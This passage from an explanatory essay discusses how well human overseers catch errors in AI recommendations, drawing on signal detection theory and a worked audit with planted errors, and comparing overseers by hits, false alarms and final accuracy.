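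People appeal only against errors that they notice and that harm them. An applicant whom a program has overrated won't complain, and a patient whose cancer was missed doesn't know there is anything to dispute. Appeals therefore can't replace checks for errors that favour the person affected or that nobody can see yet.

A named overseer also gives the public someone who must answer for a decision. That is fair only if the overseer had a realistic chance of making a better one. Otherwise the arrangement shifts blame in the way Green describes, since an overseer with 30 seconds per case may have to answer for management's staffing decision. The EDPS recommends that institutions look for the underlying cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat. Anyone who investigates such a failure, or decides whether oversight is worth its cost, needs to know how many errors the overseers could catch.

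### Oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight can reduce the risks of an AI only if people reliably detect its errors. They propose using signal detection theory to measure how well people do this. Flagging a wrong output counts as a hit, and flagging a correct one counts as a false alarm. The rates of hits and false alarms give d′, which measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and c, which measures the overseer's threshold for objecting.

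Problems on the two measures need different remedies. If overseers have a low d′, they may need better information, more time or more knowledge of the subject. If their d′ is good but they rarely object, they may fear blame or may never have seen the system fail. Langer and colleagues distinguish features of the task, the system and the person that could affect either measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on their proposal and treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. Overseers can miss these cues because of poor training, attention or motivation.

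Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors. These are harder to identify because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman with the same qualifications as a man it accepts. An overseer who sees both files can flag the difference. But if the standard is that the program should accept equal shares of men and women, an overseer who reviews one applicant at a time can't detect a violation, however attentive they are, because no single file can reveal it.

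Overseers must also be able to act on the errors they find. Article 14 helps by requiring that they can reverse an output or stop the system, but someone who correctly rejects an AI system's diagnosis still has to find the right one.

### An audit with planted errors

An organisation can measure how well its overseers detect errors by giving them recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong. The EDPS suggests planting errors regularly, provided that this harms nobody and doesn't disrupt the overseers' work, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond.

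Suppose an auditor prepares 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and gives them to three overseers. Each recommendation answers a yes-or-no question, so rejecting it means choosing the other answer. The first overseer rejects 70% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. The second rejects recommendations more or less at random. The third is as good as the first at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (a d′ of about 2.6) but is more suspicious, perhaps after a training course on automation bias.

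| | Discerning | Random | Discerning but suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations detected | 70% | 6% | 90% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Errors caught | 35 | 3 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 47 | 5 |
| Correct advice needlessly rejected | 19 | 51 | 92 |
| All overrides | 54 | 54 | 137 |
| Final decisions right | 96.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The first two overseers both override 54 recommendations, or 5.4%, which is close to the AI's error rate of 5%. The first overseer makes the AI's decisions more accurate and the second makes them less accurate, but a manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that both were doing their job.

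The suspicious overseer catches ten more errors than the first overseer but rejects 73 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 7.3 times as bad as rejecting good advice, which might be true for a missed cancer but probably isn't for most decisions about whom to interview. This overseer would rank first in a test that counted only the errors caught, even though following the AI every time would produce more right answers.

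A low override rate doesn't by itself show how well someone oversees an AI. A person who overrides five of 1,000 recommendations may have caught every error if the AI made five, but must have missed at least 45 if it made 50. A low rate also doesn't show that people copy the AI, because they may have reached the same answers alone, as judges in the Wisconsin bail trial often did.

Reviewing past decisions is less informative than planting errors, partly because the right answers are often unknown. Even when they are known, there may be too few errors to measure how well people detect them. The EDPS gives the example that an institution might sample 10% of its logged decisions. A 10% sample of the cases above would contain only about five errors. Even with all 50 errors, a detection rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, which is precise enough to show that an overseer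 does better than chance but not to rank colleagues with similar scores.

The auditor also has to be sure that the other 950 recommendations are correct. If 19 of them were mistakes that nobody knew about, the first overseer's 19 "needless" rejections could all have been right. Using cases with known outcomes avoids this problem, but for bail decisions it leaves out everyone whom a judge detained.

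The planted errors should be about as difficult and as common as the AI's real ones, to avoid the problems that made some of the medical experiments hard to interpret. If the AI is normally wrong once in 200 cases, a detection rate measured with one error in 20 may be higher than the rate in normal use.

The EDPS also recommends testing overseers from time to time without the system. If comparable staff judge the same 1,000 cases alone and get 45 of the 50 planted cases right, but overseers who see the AI's advice catch only 35 of the errors, the advice has led overseers to miss errors they could have caught. The organisation could try showing the advice later or giving people more time. If the staff working alone also get only 35 right, automation bias is probably not the main problem, and the overseers need better information about the cases or more training in the work itself.
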